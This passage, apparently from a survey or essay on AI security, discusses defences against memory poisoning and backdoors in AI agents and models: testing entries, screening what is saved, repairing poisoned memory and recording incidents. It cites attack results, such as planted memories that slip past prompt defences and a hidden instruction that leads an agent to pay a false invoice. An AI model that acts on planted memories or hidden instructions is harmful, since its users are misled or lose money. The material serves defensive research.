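A defender can test a memory entry without retraining the model by running the same question with and without the entry. *MemPoison* (2026) applied this test to entries planted by an attacker and found that most of the poisoned answers became clean without the planted entry. *Visual Inception* (2026), which studies AI agents that make recommendations, uses the idea as a defence, rerunning the agent without each retrieved memory in turn and measuring how much the output changes.

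But a change in the output isn't necessarily an error. RONI has a quiz set with known labels, and there is no equivalent for a user's life. Deleting the correct note that she is vegetarian would change her dinner suggestions considerably, and deleting the false note about the Seaview would also change the assistant's answers. The test shows that both notes affect the answers, but not which one is true.

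Duplicates are another problem. If the memory contains two notes about the beach, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both look harmless. RONI avoids this by adding each message separately to a sample of existing mail. A memory defense could similarly add each note by itself to a set of notes the operator already trusts. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten retrieved notes have 1,024 possible subsets. *Visual Inception* reports that several poisoned memories with the same goal raised the attack's success by 6.7%, but leaves a full analysis of such combinations to later work.

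A false note about one hotel also resembles a focused email, because a general set of test questions probably wouldn't cover it. Testing notes when the agent retrieves them solves this, since the user's own question is the test question. But with ten retrieved notes, each question would need ten extra runs of the agent.

### Screening what goes into memory

Most memory defences judge an entry by its content or source. Sunil and colleagues describe a gate that combines several checks into a trust score and saves only entries that score above a threshold. *When Agents Remember Too Much* adds a second screen when the agent retrieves an entry. This screen keeps an entry containing an instruction only if the entry came from a trusted source.

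*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* explains why filtering the text that reaches the model, the defense that follows from the deployment label, often isn't enough. A false memory can look like any other fact and contain no suspicious command for a filter to find. The paper argues for checking entries when the agent writes them to memory and recording where each one came from. This is closer to screening training data, so the wide reading is more useful to a defender here.

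Pulipaka and colleagues found that instructions warning the assistant against planted memories were fragile. With optimised instructions, Kimi-K2.6 saved the false memory in 6.2% of one set of tests, but the figure rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted his text to the defence. Detectors that read the model's internal activity looked more promising. They would rank a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one over 95% of the time, though that figure alone doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would face.

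Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what screening costs when nobody is attacking. He ran four defences on five long conversations, three times each:

| Defence | When it acts | What it blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known attack phrases | Before saving | Nothing | 0% |
| Check that the text came from the user | Before saving | Nothing | 0% |
| Language model judges each message | Before saving | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
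| Language model judges each retrieved memory | Before answering | 2.2% of judgements | 3.0% |

The source check could not block anything because the test treated every message as the user's own. The screen at retrieval withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and an audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. The screen received only a short extract, without the conversation it came from, and could withhold the same memory repeatedly.

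No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points. The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show what these defences would catch. Bhowmik also cites a prompt-injection detector whose false alarms reduced GPT-4o's score on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### After the attacker has gone

Blocking the watch seller ends his "timepiece" attack, but the word scores damaged by the dictionary emails stay damaged even after their sender is blocked. This is the strongest practical argument for the influence axis, because an operator who knows an attack is causative knows to look for stored state that needs restoring.

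How an operator restores a system's state depends on the kind of state. An operator can restore weights by going back to an earlier copy or retraining without the poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues also describe approximate "unlearning" methods, which adjust the weights to remove the influence of particular records. These methods take less computation than retraining but offer weaker guarantees.

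Memory seems easier to repair because an operator can delete an entry. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested repair on 24 combinations of memory software, agent and language model. Repair removed the planted memory in 86.3% of the successfully poisoned cases, but only 62.5% passed the check that harmless memories had survived. A test of removal alone would have missed the loss of harmless memories, which was the more common failure.

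*memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for memory operations and reports a test, PurgeBench, that penalises both failures. The test plants 30 false entries and scores the recovery as

score = harmonic mean of (share of false entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the false entries coming back.

If an operator removes 27 of the 30 malicious entries, keeps 60% of the useful memory, and none of the removed entries come back, the score is 0.72, the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.6. Doing nothing scores zero, as does wiping the memory. Detectors that looked only for suspicious content scored 0.036. A record of where each entry came from helped recovery most, presumably because it lets an operator remove everything from, say, the Seaview's website. The same developers built both the format and the test, so an independent trial would be useful.

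Deleting the original entry may not be enough. Yang and colleagues count an attack as spreading when the agent writes new false entries or rewrites a harmless entry to include the false claim. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues that repair should cover summaries and other material derived from the original. It applies the same principle to models, where a bad set of added weights may already have been merged into a checkpoint. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work that found leftover content after deletion and called verified forgetting an open problem.

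Operators who have an old snapshot of the whole memory can also restore it, but they lose the useful entries saved since. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more selective method that traces which actions depended on the faulty memory and redoes only the affected steps, though some faults recurred. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious entries while reinforcing the others, which might do less harm than immediate deletion when a suspicion is mistaken.

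The claim that blocking the attacker ends an exploratory attack is harder to defend when the attacker has stolen data. The website can ban its rival, but the rival still has the rent formula. Clinic A still knows the age and admissions of Clinic B's patient. Neither theft changed the learner, so it needs no repair, but neither victim can get the information back. A copied model also lets an attacker rehearse later attacks on his own computer, where the owner can't limit his queries. The influence label correctly describes the state of the learner, but an exploratory attack can still have lasting effects.

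Defenders need to prevent such losses. Differential privacy protects people in the training data by limiting how much a model's output can reveal about any one record, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee against someone copying the model.

### The case for the stage view

The stage view shows more clearly who should act. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. A data publisher can supply hashes so that developers can detect replaced content. A developer can filter the training data and test the finished model. An operator can limit queries, keep logs and decide what an assistant may save.

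Suppose a travel agency finds that its assistant has a backdoor from pre-training. The attack is causative, but the agency can't act on that label by inspecting the training data or retraining the model. Knowing that the attack happened during pre-training, the agency can take the problem to its supplier. Meanwhile, it can limit what the assistant is allowed to do.

The stage also determines which controls are still possible and how much work they take. If the operator of a mail filter finds a poisoned email on Thursday, before the filter is retrained on Friday, deleting the email is enough. By Saturday, the operator also has to restore or retrain the filter, even though the attack is causative on both days.

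However, the best stage for a defence is sometimes different from the stage of the attack. A jailbreak happens in deployment, but Vassilev and colleagues list defences against it in pre-training, later training, evaluation and deployment. One company may also collect data, update its system and serve users all at once, in which case the stages don't divide duties between different parties.

### What the influence axis misses

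The tampered checkpoint falls outside the original definition of a causative attack, and it hardly counts as exploratory either, since the attacker changed the model itself. Under the wide reading it is causative, because weights are stored state. That classification helps a defender choose the right repair but not the right defence, because the attack involves no training message for RONI to test.

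Hashes can show that a downloaded model is the one the supplier published, but they don't help if the supplier published a bad one, so the choice of supplier matters more. Vassilev and colleagues describe the Dropout Attack, in which an attacker manipulates the randomness used in training so that the model does badly on chosen classes, which checking the training data wouldn't reveal. They call protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

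A defender also learns little from the influence axis about actions in the outside world. If a hidden instruction causes an agent to pay a false invoice, the attack is exploratory and there may be nothing in the agent to restore, but the money is gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may even pay twice, by resending its request in slightly different words, unless the system keeps a record of payments already made. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey included any way to roll back.

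The influence axis does not measure how long a change lasts or how many people it reaches, which an operator needs to know when deciding what to fix first. For example, malicious images that affect a single batch and a poisoned model that misleads everyone who uses it are both causative.

### Recording both labels

An operator could put both labels in an incident report and add the stored state, the people affected and whoever is able to repair it. Two of the cases might then look like this:

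| | False note about the Seaview | Backdoor in the travel agency's model |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence** | Causative, wide reading only | Causative on both readings |
| **When it entered** | In service, through a web page | In pre-training, through poisoned data |
| **Stored state** | One user's memory | The model's weights |
| **Who may be affected** | That user | Every customer of the supplier |
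| **Who can repair it** | The user or the operator | The supplier |

This takes more work than choosing one word, and an operator won't be able to complete every line on the first day. For the Seaview, the influence line would have to stay blank until someone had switched off the assistant's memory and asked it about the beach.
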